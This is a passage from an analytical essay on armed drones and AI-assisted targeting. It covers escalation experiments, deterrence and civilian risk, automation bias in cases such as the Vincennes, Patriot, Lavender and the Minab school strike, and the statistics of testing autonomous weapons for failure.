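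The enemy in the games was fictional and could not respond, so a team that ordered a show of force never found out whether the enemy would fire on those forces too. The Predator was an old model, and one player joked that the enemy was helping to retire it. Another said that losing a very sensitive aircraft could justify a raid or a strike on the wreckage. The loss of a new drone full of secret equipment might therefore lead to a response closer to the one for a crewed aircraft.

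Commanders with troops under fire have different priorities from planners at a headquarters, and they do not always most trust the aircraft whose loss would matter least to the air force. Political scientists Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider studied soldiers who direct air strikes from the ground and found that they tended to prefer crewed aircraft when their own troops were in danger. These soldiers wanted a pilot who shared some of the risk and could see the surroundings.

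### What voters will accept

In a separate experiment for his dissertation, Lin-Greenberg asked 1,609 American adults about the attack on the chemical weapons plant, varying both the force and its chance of success. The table gives the share who approved.

| Force | Low likelihood of success | High likelihood of success |
|---|---|---|
| Ground troops | 16% | 53% |
| Crewed aircraft | 20% | 61% |
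| Drones | 40% | 77% |

Drones raised approval by about 24 percentage points over ground troops in both cases, but a good chance of success raised it by at least 37 points for every type of force. More people approved of sending soldiers on a mission likely to succeed than of sending drones on one likely to fail. A smaller survey of 303 people, who were asked to decide whether to launch, found no significant difference between the three forces. The effect on the public is therefore less reliable than the effect on officers. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, a book also based on survey experiments with Americans, describes the effects as "important but nuanced".

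A 2016 CNAS survey experiment, *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, asked 259 Americans when they would deploy or shoot down drones and crewed aircraft. Almost 52% would send drones into disputed airspace where they had a 50% chance of being lost, about ten percentage points more than would send crewed aircraft. If a rival sent the aircraft, 72% would shoot it down if it was a drone and 45% if it was crewed. If the rival had already shot down one of their country's drones, 23% would shoot down the rival's next aircraft in retaliation, compared with 64% if the lost aircraft had been crewed. A group of 656 people recruited for their interest in defence gave similar answers.

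Rivals' greater willingness to shoot at drones makes the moral-hazard problem worse. If they are 1.6 times as likely to fire at a drone as at a crewed aircraft, based on the 72% and 45% figures, the chance of a shootdown in the illustrative case rises from 20% to 32%. Twenty flights then lead to an expected 6.4 shootdowns and 0.64 retaliations. The government still has reason to fly, since the expected loss per flight is only 3.2.

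CNAS also surveyed 263 people in India, who were considerably more willing than the Americans to escalate over a lost drone. The difference between their answers for drones and for crewed aircraft was not statistically significant. CNAS suggests that Indians are more willing to escalate because they are more used to clashes over Kashmir. If so, restraint over drones may be weakest between neighbours who already shoot at each other, where it would be most useful. Across the whole sample, people who had served in the military were also more willing than others to escalate over a drone. This seems at odds with the calm reaction of Lin-Greenberg's players, but they could choose a response short of shooting, while CNAS asked only about shooting down the next aircraft.

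### What governments have done

Governments do not assign drones at random, so real incidents are harder to interpret than experiments. The closest thing to a fair comparison is from 2015, when Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October and a Russian jet in November. After the first incident, Russia denied losing an aircraft and did not visibly retaliate. After the second, in which a pilot died, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and a supply convoy in Syria, sent warships with air defences to the Mediterranean and imposed sanctions. Little else had changed between the two incidents, but Russia could hardly have denied losing the jet, so some of the difference in its response may come from publicity rather than grief or anger.

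On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a surveillance drone worth about $130 million, over the Gulf region. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) says no wider war followed because the aircraft was a drone. President Trump gave this reason himself, saying "We had nobody in the drone". But he had approved air strikes before calling them off, and the United States responded with a cyberattack instead. He wrote the next day that a general had told him to expect 150 deaths, which he considered out of proportion to the loss of a drone. If the targets had been empty radar sites, he might well have gone ahead. The case gives only narrow support to the idea that leaders hold back from retaliating when the aircraft lost is a drone.

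The loss of an American Reaper over the Black Sea on 14 March 2023 caused less alarm. Two Russian fighters dumped fuel on the drone in international airspace, one of them struck its propeller, and its operators had to bring it down in the sea. Washington summoned the Russian ambassador, published the drone's video and went on flying in the region. It could treat the collision as reckless flying rather than a deliberate attack, which it could not do with the Iranian missile.

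Later cases are less clear. In the spring of 2025 the Houthis in Yemen shot down seven Reapers in about six weeks. Lin-Greenberg had warned that repeated losses could lead to tougher responses if they reduced what a force could do, but the American response is hard to judge because the United States was already bombing the Houthis. In May 2025 India and Pakistan sent large numbers of drones at each other. The drones may have given each side an alternative to a heavier attack, but within days both were firing missiles at air bases.

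Russian flights over NATO countries in 2025 fit the experiments better. According to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, NATO members typically tried to shoot down Russian drones, but when three Russian fighters entered Estonian airspace in September, allied jets intercepted them without firing. Estonia expelled a Russian diplomat. Russia did not treat the destruction of its drones as a reason for war.

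These cases show how governments respond to losses, but the moral-hazard argument also depends on governments flying more missions when no crew is at risk. Lin-Greenberg gives the example of an Iranian drone that Pakistan shot down in June 2017, after several similar incursions that year. Iran had rarely entered Pakistani airspace before, although it had hundreds of crewed aircraft capable of doing so. Its larger drone fleet is a plausible explanation for the increase, but Iran may also have had new reasons to spy on its neighbour.

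History also suggests that the illustrative 50% chance of retaliation for the loss of a crewed aircraft is high. The Soviet Union and China shot down dozens of American aircraft during the Cold War, and the United States usually responded to the loss of a crewed aircraft with a diplomatic protest. After North Korea killed 31 Americans aboard a reconnaissance plane in 1969, the United States assembled a large force but did not attack. If governments retaliate for only one crewed loss in ten, replacing crewed aircraft with drones prevents much less retaliation, and extra flights can more easily cancel out the benefit.

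In *The Remote Revolution* (2025), Lin-Greenberg combines his experiments with historical cases and expects "more but milder conflicts" (quoted in Schleusener, *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons*). That is a reasonable reading of the evidence so far. But the book's blurb goes too far in saying that the findings "prove conclusively" that drones are far less destabilising than people commonly argue. Lin-Greenberg himself calls his predictions "probabilistic rather than deterministic". His wargames also used drones with human pilots, so they cannot show whether machines that react to each other too fast for ministers to intervene would add to the danger.

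### Why the United States bought the drones it did

A government's attitude to casualties also affects which weapons it owns. Schneider and Macdonald studied the history of American uncrewed weapons, from mines to drones, for *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025). At a Hoover Institution launch, they said each service's view of itself influenced purchases most. The Air Force, for example, favoured uncrewed aircraft that did much the same work as its crewed ones. The Navy turned a planned attack drone for aircraft carriers into a refuelling aircraft.

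The belief that technology advances in leaps and that whoever moves first wins also mattered, as Coventry (2026) explains in a book review. So did the belief that the American public will not tolerate casualties, which officers took from Vietnam and later events reinforced. General John Jumper, who became one of the Air Force's champions of drones, had been closely involved when the enemy shot down an American fighter over Bosnia and the pilot needed a difficult rescue.

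This history complicates the moral-hazard argument because it suggests that leaders who already feared casualties bought the drones. A comparison of countries with and without drones would then mix the effect of the weapon with the effect of that fear. Schneider and Macdonald explain drone purchases but do not test whether owning drones makes a president bolder.

Officers may misjudge how the public reacts to casualties. Schneider said her training taught her, when she joined the Air Force in 2005, that public support falls as casualties rise. She later found that the research was more complicated, and that Americans object to casualties mainly when they don't believe in a war or expect to lose it. The survey of 1,609 adults is consistent with this. Leaders who overestimate how much casualties reduce public support will also overestimate how much political freedom drones give them, and may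 begin a drone campaign that becomes unpopular for other reasons, such as failure.

### Threats with nobody at stake

If leaders see little risk in using drones, their enemies may not take a threat to use them seriously. The usual theory is that a threat is more believable when it involves a sacrifice or risk that a bluffing government wouldn't accept. Stationing a battalion in an ally's border town makes a promise to defend that ally convincing, since an invader would have to kill some of the soldiers and their government would then find it hard to stay out. Stationing drones there instead is much weaker evidence of that commitment. The evidence that officers respond mildly to the loss of a drone is reassuring in a crisis, but it also gives less reason to expect that a drone patrol will deter an attack.

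Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in *Cheap fights, credible threats* that a threat can be stronger when the side making it would lose little by carrying it out. An enemy who expects the other side to tire of casualties has a reason to hold out. Suppose a government values an objective at 50, and each month of fighting brings losses worth 10 with crewed aircraft or 2 with drones. The enemy would have to hold out for five months against crewed aircraft, but 25 against drones, before the government's losses equalled the value of the objective. Zegart adds that drones make punishment more certain when they can watch a target and strike it precisely.

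Zegart surveyed 259 experienced foreign officers studying at two American military colleges between 2015 and 2017, who found costly signals less credible than theorists had assumed. The survey measured opinions about hypothetical threats rather than how governments behave under them. According to Stanford News' *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*, Zegart was writing about future drones resembling uncrewed fighter jets, not Predators, Reapers or small quadcopters. Her claim is strongest when only one side has armed drones. About 100 countries now have military drones of some kind, so that advantage is becoming less common.

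Kelly Grieco and J. Wesley Hutto take a less favourable view of drones used against terrorists. According to their abstract, quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021), drones can do heavy damage but are a poor means of communicating clearly and of making threats and assurances credible. Without a credible assurance that the strikes will end if it stops its attacks, a group has little reason to stop. Because a drone can stay overhead for months at low cost, the threat of more strikes is easy to believe, but a promise to end them is much harder to believe.

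The two views are compatible if they apply to enemies with different doubts. An enemy who doubts the other government's endurance should take drones seriously. An enemy who doubts that the government cares enough to fight a larger war learns little from them, because a month of strikes at a cost of 2 is worthwhile even to a government that values the objective at only 3. The second doubt is usually the important one for a promise to defend an ally against invasion, so replacing a garrison with drones would be risky.

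### Moving the danger to civilians

In *The New Western Way of War* (2005), the British sociologist Martin Shaw described risk transfer, arguing that Western governments, worried about losing support at home, fought in ways that protected their own soldiers and left civilians in more danger. NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999 is the standard example. For much of the campaign, pilots stayed above about 15,000 feet to avoid Serbian air defences. No allied airman died in combat, while Human Rights Watch counted roughly 500 civilian deaths. Flying lower would have prevented only some of these deaths, since others came from choosing the wrong target.

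A drone can weaken the trade-off between protecting the crew and protecting civilians. Its operators can fly it lower than they would dare to fly a crewed aircraft, and watch a house for hours before deciding whether to strike. For a single strike, that should often be safer for civilians as well as for the crew. But commanders may order more strikes when no crew is at risk, and this moral hazard can undo the gain. If each drone strike kills half as many civilians as a crewed one, but commanders order three times as many, civilian deaths rise by 50%.

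*The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* (2022) reports a survey from March 2021 in which the public's judgments about strikes depended on why a government used drones and how it limited them to protect civilians. That gives leaders some reason for restraint if people find out what happened. Schleusener wants Congress to require that a named person make every decision to kill with a remote or autonomous weapon, and that delegated authority expire unless Congress renews it every two years. These rules would restore some of the political risk that drones remove. Congress would have to decide whether an officer who approves the launch of a weapon that searches for its own targets counts as the person who made the decision to kill.

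The best argument that uncrewed weapons can protect civilians is that a machine does not have to defend itself. Suppose 20 drivers in a year fail to stop 100 metres from a checkpoint, and one of them is carrying a bomb. Soldiers who fire at that distance to save themselves will shoot at 19 innocent people. If 17 of the 19 brake within the next 80 metres, a robot that waits will shoot at only two innocent people, though the bomber may destroy the robot.

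A robot at a checkpoint can wait longer than a soldier before firing only if the army is willing to lose it and keeps its soldiers outside the blast range. If the checkpoint protects a barracks ten metres behind it, the robot has to fire as early as a soldier would. Drone crews face the same pressure when they are defending people elsewhere. On 29 August 2021 an American drone crew, in no danger themselves, followed a white car around Kabul for about eight hours. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members at the city's airport, and commanders believed the car was carrying another bomb there. The strike they ordered killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

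## Whether human approval works at machine speed

An American drone crew watched a white car in Kabul for eight hours before people approved a strike on it. Human approval did not prevent the deaths, because everyone interpreted the video through the same mistaken belief about the driver. Software can now propose targets much faster than a crew can follow cars. The Pentagon responds to concerns about this by saying that a human remains in the loop, but how reassuring that is depends on what the human can do.

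### What approval has to contain

Suppose a program recommends bombing a warehouse, and an officer must approve or reject the strike. For her decision to make a difference, she needs enough time to examine the case and evidence that comes from neither the program nor the database it used. She must be competent to interpret that evidence and know how the program tends to fail. She also needs the authority to refuse without being penalized, whether by a reprimand or by a reputation for slowing things down.

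Independent information is the easiest of these conditions to overlook. If the program is wrong about one target in ten, and the officer's fresh photographs mislead her in a tenth of those cases, she will approve only one wrong target per hundred recommendations. If she instead checks against the same file that misled the program, she will approve nearly all of its mistakes, however long she looks.

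Even a small penalty for rejecting targets can influence officers' decisions. If officers had to explain every rejected target in writing, as Hegseth now requires for rejected counter-drone requests, approving a target would be easier because it would require no explanation.

### Two accidents in air defence

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar tracking with weapons control, soon detected the airliner and showed it climbing. The airliner's transponder, a radio that answers queries automatically, sent a civilian code.

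The crew then misread or overlooked this information. A sailor reported a military code associated with Iran's F-14 fighters, probably because his equipment was still querying aircraft at the airport. Another looked for the flight in the airline timetable and missed it. The ship sent radio warnings, most of them on a military frequency that airliners do not monitor, and got no reply. An officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain acknowledged him. Crew members began calling out that it was descending towards the ship, although the system's data showed it climbing. About seven minutes after the airliner took off, the ship fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board.

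The navy's investigators found that Aegis recorded the aircraft's altitude and transponder code correctly, but people had to work out what these meant. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) therefore goes a little too far in saying that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected this output.

The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and he had full authority to wait. But he relied on what his crew called out, and he knew what could happen to a captain who held fire. A year earlier an Iraqi jet had attacked another American ship in the Gulf, USS Stark, killing 37 sailors, and the navy had removed its captain for failing to defend it.

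In 2003, crews of the Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, made the opposite mistake. On 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because its flight path fitted very broad criteria. The crew queried the aircraft's identification system and got no valid answer. Some of their communications equipment had not arrived, so they could not easily ask headquarters whether anyone else saw a missile. They had about a minute to decide, and if the computer was right, they were the target. They fired and killed both airmen.

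Ten days later, Patriot batteries tracked a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, an officer told a crew to make its launchers ready, and because the system was in automatic mode, they fired. The missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents to a cascade of human and machine failures in an organisation that used automatic settings by default.

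The Patriot crews are the standard military example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The Vincennes is an example of algorithm aversion, the rejection of a machine's output in favour of a worse human judgment. Telling crews to trust their systems more might have saved Flight 655, but would have made the Patriot accidents more likely. Both crews needed to check the claim of an attack against other evidence. The Vincennes had the data on its own consoles, and the captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, later said he had judged the same aircraft to be no threat. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had much less evidence to use.

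### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily people change their minds on a machine's advice. They recruited 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the wings and tail, and practised five times. In ten further rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. They then usually received advice from a human analyst or an AI. The advice was right or wrong at random, and they could keep their answer or switch.

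The participants switched in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. It was about 20% among people with the least background, peaked at 25% among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence, because people with a little knowledge think they understand a tool before they have learned its limits. If they are right, an officer given a one-hour introduction to a targeting program could be worse at checking it than one given no introduction.

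The curve includes switches to correct advice, so it does not directly measure mistakes. Participants also identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly on average, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to listen to almost any tested adviser. When the adviser was described as extensively tested, they switched most often for a human. When it was described as still in testing, they switched more often for the AI, so they seem to have given unfinished software the benefit of the doubt.

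In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were of similar age and had attended university. The cadets switched in 14% of the rounds with advice, and the civilians in 23%. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was still in testing, while the civilians hardly responded to this information. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference to the cadets. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias and suggest that military education may be the reason.

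The cadets were also better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% right in practice, compared with 52% for the civilians, and people who are good at a task need less advice. This probably explains only a small part of the nine-point gap in switching, because in the larger study each extra correct answer in practice went with a drop of only about one percentage point. But the civilians took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets were volunteers earning a small course bonus, not tired officers under pressure to give a general an answer.

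The experiments tested time pressure and, to some extent, competence, but not authority or penalties. Nobody ordered the participants to approve or blamed them for saying no.

Other research suggests that a more reliable tool can make its users worse at checking it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. A reviewer whose program is right 99 times out of 100 gets used to approving its output. Experience does not reliably protect against these errors. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a study in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI's recommendation, and another in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones, meaning that they more often failed to act because the automation raised no alarm.

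### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israel has used two controversial decision-support systems in Gaza. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender rated people by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, according to an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. The investigation relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

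The officers said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war, and that the army approved its use after a sample check found it right about 90% of the time. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the target was a man. Two said the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander.

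At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or three weeks of ten-hour days. An error rate of 10% would mean about 3,700 people wrongly marked, though the army did not attack everyone on the list. The reported check that a target was male would not have found many of these errors, because most men in Gaza did not belong to an armed group.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and that the military assesses the expected civilian harm before each strike.

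Citing later reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin, Kahn and colleagues also write that the +972 account was probably wrong to claim that operators had only seconds to decide. They write that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted. If so, the commanders' choice of threshold mattered more than how long operators had. A reviewer with ten minutes could have caught more mistakes, but could not have changed the commanders' decision to accept a one-in-ten chance of having the wrong man.

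The officers' figures are for Lavender, and the public knows much less about how people check Gospel's recommendations. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that a machine had produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 war, whereas the army had once produced about 50 a year in Gaza. If an army speeds up target production that much without adding reviewers, each target will get far less attention.

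### Maven in Iran and the school in Minab

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data to help staffs find targets and plan attacks on them. Before 2026, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to do the work of a cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq with only 20, according to Kahn and colleagues. The Pentagon has not published a comparable figure for Iran. The best account of Maven's use there is a Bloomberg investigation based on unnamed officials, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign. Maven cut the time needed for much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes.

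A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds. This strike rate does not measure how long anyone spent on a review, because staff prepared the list beforehand and many people worked on it at once. Staff could use the several hours that software saves them to check targets, but the officials said that in this case the demand for an overwhelming first attack shortened the time for finalising targets.

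On that first day, 28 February, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Pentagon officials planned to hold back their report on the strike until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. They do not appear to have published it since, so what is known about the cause comes from leaks.

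The accounts agree that the intelligence was out of date. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military base, and the US database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated it from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows brightly painted walls and a soccer pitch. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The staff fed the old entry into Maven with other possible targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day.

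The officials told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command, which ran the attack, relied too much on Maven. They expected it to flag old or inconsistent information, which would make this an error of omission. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

CNN reported in July that warnings did exist. Two of its sources said that, for the sake of "expediency", senior commanders bypassed alerts that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date (KEYT carried a later CNN report that repeats this). The alerts were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Both accounts could be true if the alerts reached the commanders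 but not the staff who were relying on Maven. If the commanders did see them, better software would probably not have prevented the strike on the school.

The leaks therefore support only the conclusion that an old record put the school on the list and that the people who should have rechecked it did not. Overreliance on AI may have contributed, but nothing published shows that an algorithm mistook the school for a military building. It is also unclear whether the software or a person gave the site its place on the first day's list. United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) similarly criticizes the use of outdated intelligence. The legal duty to check is the same whether an old record reaches the commander through Maven or on paper.

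In recent years it had also become routine, though not mandatory, for specialists in preventing civilian harm to map a target's surroundings and suggest safer ways to attack it. Hegseth had cut these teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people across the Pentagon, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten to one. None of them reviewed the Minab site. If a review takes 30 minutes, 1,000 targets would take one person 50 ten-hour days, or ten people five days. Officials do not know whether a review would have caught the mistake, though the site's painted walls and soccer pitch were visible from space.

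The table compares four cases using the five conditions.

| Condition | Vincennes | Patriot and the Tornado | Lavender, according to +972 | Minab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 minutes 40 seconds | About a minute | About 20 seconds | Shortened; no figure per target |
| Independent information | Aboard the ship, but misread | Very little | Very little | Available for years, but unused |
| Competence | Trained, but confused under stress | Trained to trust the system | Little sign that officers knew when it failed | Some staff misunderstood what Maven would flag |
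| Authority to refuse | Full | Full | Unclear in practice | Commanders had it |
| Freedom from penalty | Doubtful after the Stark | None, if the missile had been real | Officers described pressure for more targets | Unknown, but the orders put speed first |

### Remedies

Requiring users to check a second source is the best-supported safeguard against automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), for the finding that the most effective designs make users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations from the software may increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI.

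The second source can be automated. In the Bloomberg article on the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, carried by NDTV, several targeting experts hoped for automatic checks against public sites such as Google Maps, which would flag anomalies for people to review. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some anomalies. This is a sensible use of AI if the check draws on different data, because a second program that uses the same old database will produce the same result as the first.

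Approving targets together saves time that reviewers could spend on a better check. Group approval makes sense for a discrete, recently verified group, such as the launchers and radar of one air-defence battery. It would have been dangerous in Minab, where the mistake was to treat a separate building as part of the compound beside it.

Random audits are a good way to estimate how many targets are wrong, but they will probably miss a rare error, even a disastrous one. Suppose auditors thoroughly check 50 of 1,000 targets before an attack. If 50 of the 1,000 are wrong, the auditors have a better than 90% chance of finding at least one, and can stop the attack while the staff recheck the rest. If only one is wrong, and it is a school, they have a 5% chance of finding it. Airports also test the reviewers themselves, by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens. A targeting staff could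 do the same with false targets, as long as the system removes each one before anybody can fire at it.

Limiting how many approvals each reviewer can give per hour protects the time for each decision. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people switched their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which combined shorter times with more hidden features. This is only indirect evidence for a cap, and nobody seems to have tested one on a targeting staff. With a cap of ten an hour each, ten reviewers would take ten hours to review 1,000 targets. A force could still launch a large first attack, but it would have to employ enough reviewers.

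In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that humans have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal attack, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for urgent defence. Five seconds might be enough to notice that a weapon is pointing at an ambulance, but it is far too short to find out that a compound has become a school. A law that set this minimum could therefore make a very weak check look adequate.

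Another proposal is to replace consent with a veto, so that the weapon fires unless somebody stops it. For a ship's gun facing a missile, this may be the only form of human control that is fast enough. But under a veto, doing nothing has the same effect as approving. Kahn and colleagues note that psychologists have found people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. A reviewer who fails to veto a bad strike may therefore feel less responsible than one who had to authorise it. Consent is the safer default when there is time for it, because the strike is then delayed if the reviewer is unsure or distracted.

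A force could also let software decide the easy cases and leave the hard ones to people. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) tested this in an online fact-checking experiment. People made less effort when the AI was confident, but they also gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own evidence. The best policy was to automate the cases in which the AI was confident and send people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. This policy is reasonable for fact-checking but risky for choosing targets. The school, which a database had listed as a military site for years, would probably have counted as an easy case, so nobody would have looked at it.

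### Comparing people and machines fairly

The best argument against relying on human approval is that people make bad decisions under fire. Ramos, who argues for human judgment, describes one of his own. In 2009 his Ranger platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised the team to fire, but they fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks a system that flagged contradictions between his sources might have changed the outcome.

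A fair comparison gives the person and the machine the same task, evidence and time. It should also count every decision, because famous accidents are a poor guide to error rates. In the 2003 Iraq war, the largely automatic Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so two of their 11 engagements were mistakes. That error rate is very high, but there is no equivalent figure for crews working by hand against the same missiles. Those crews might have hit fewer friendly aircraft and let more missiles through.

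The argument against relying on people is often right for narrow recognition tasks. The cadets were young, trained and under no time pressure, yet they misidentified 23% of the practice aircraft. Software that misidentified only 5% in realistic conditions would be more accurate, and a person who overruled it on a hunch would usually add errors.

But many of the targets that software recommends are buildings and other fixed sites, which nobody has to choose under fire. Such software should be compared with an analyst who has several hours at a desk and access to recent images. That analyst will also make mistakes, as the people behind the Kabul strike did. An automatic system would not have been under stress, but if it had used the database entry for Minab, it would have had no better information than the staff.

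The options also usually include having a person review a machine's recommendations. Suppose a program recommends 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong. If it acts alone, or if a reviewer approves everything, the force makes 50 wrong strikes. A reviewer with good independent evidence might stop 40 of them and mistakenly reject 5% of the valid targets, which is about 48. The force then makes ten wrong strikes and loses or delays about 48 valid ones. This is usually a good trade for buildings, since most will still be there the next day, but it would be disastrous for incoming missiles.

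Volume matters here as it did for the illustrative brigade, because a program that makes fewer mistakes per target can still cause more wrong strikes if it produces many more targets. The claims that the machine is more accurate and that it kills more civilians could therefore both be true.

### Control or a signature

Human approval is a form of control when reviewers can refuse and have a realistic way to discover when they should. A force can test this by planting false targets among real ones and counting how often reviewers reject them. If reviewers approve nearly all the false targets, the force should not count their approval as a safeguard, even if its rules require a human in the loop. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that over-reliance on a system can erode a user's ability to control it meaningfully.

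Where approval fails this test, it only records who is answerable. That is still useful because investigators need to know who signed, and a commander who expects to answer for a strike may examine it more carefully. But it can also put blame on the wrong people. In November 2026 Iran's embassy in South Africa threatened two officers of the American destroyer that it accuses of launching the missiles at Minab, according to NDTV's *"Will Find You": Iran Threatens 2 US Officers Who "Ordered" Minab Attack* (2026). A ship's crew normally receives coordinates for such a missile and cannot see the building. More senior people had decided how many targets to hit on the first day, whether to recheck the old intelligence and whether to involve the civilian-harm specialists.

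## Whether the risk of machine failure can be measured before use

If people often can't catch a machine's mistakes in time, then before accepting the risk of using it, a commander needs to know roughly how often it makes mistakes and how much harm each one can do.

### How much damage a failure can do

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) distinguishes the chance that a weapon does something its operator did not intend from its damage potential, which is the harm it can do before somebody corrects it or it stops. Damage potential depends on what the weapon carries, where it operates, how fast it fires, how much ammunition it has, how far it can travel and how long people take to intervene. An intercontinental bomber carrying 40,000 pounds of bombs has far more damage potential than a small drone armed with a pistol, even if their software is equally reliable.

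A simple formula combines the two quantities:

Expected harm per mission = chance of failure × wrong shots before the weapon stops × harm per wrong shot

After a fault, the number of wrong shots is the rate of fire multiplied by the time people need to stop the weapon, up to the number of shots it carries. For example, a robotic launcher might carry 12 missiles and fire one every 20 seconds. If an operator needs a minute to notice a fault and switch the launcher off, it fires about three missiles at the wrong targets. If nobody can reach it, it fires all 12. The unsupervised launcher would have to fail a quarter as often to be as safe as the supervised one.

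This is why Scharre describes a person in or on the loop as a fail-safe. The operator may not prevent the first wrong shot but can often prevent the next. He adds that a chance to intervene can be an illusion, as when an inattentive driver has to grab the wheel of a self-driving car at highway speed.

Engineers can usually calculate an upper limit on the damage a machine could do from its design alone, since a launcher with 12 missiles can fire at most 12. The chance of failure is much harder to know because it has to be estimated from tests.

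### How many tests it takes

If a drone attacks the wrong object on a fraction *p* of its missions, and the missions are independent, the chance of *n* missions in a row without this failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A drone that fails once in 1,000 missions has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, so a drone that passes 3,000 trials probably fails less often than that. In general, after *n* trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*.

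The table shows what different numbers of trials would cost if each trial used up one drone. It uses the prices of a Ukrainian night drone with lock-on and a long-range attack drone of the kind the United States might need in the Pacific.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Cost at $700 a drone | Cost at $300,000 a drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | $21,000 | $9 million |
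| 300 | 1% | $210,000 | $90 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $2.1 million | $900 million |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | $21 million | $9 billion |

After a single failure, testers would need more trials, about 4,700 in total, to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If engineers fix the fault, strictly speaking the count should start again, because they have changed the drone.

The trials also have to resemble real use. Tests that never include a bus can't show whether a drone would attack one. When the illustrative brigade launched ten times as many drones, it needed an error rate below 0.075% to stay under one wrong strike a day. Showing that the rate is that low takes about 4,000 error-free trials. If the errors that matter happen only near civilian vehicles, and only one trial in ten includes one, it takes 40,000.

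Testers have cheaper methods. They can fit a dummy warhead and recover the drone, or replay recorded video through its software thousands of times overnight. These methods find many faults, but only in situations that somebody recorded or thought of. Scharre gives the example of the F-22 fighter's first deployment to the Pacific, when a group of F-22s lost all their onboard computer systems while crossing the international date line and the air force nearly lost the aircraft. No test had revealed the fault, although everybody knew about the date line.

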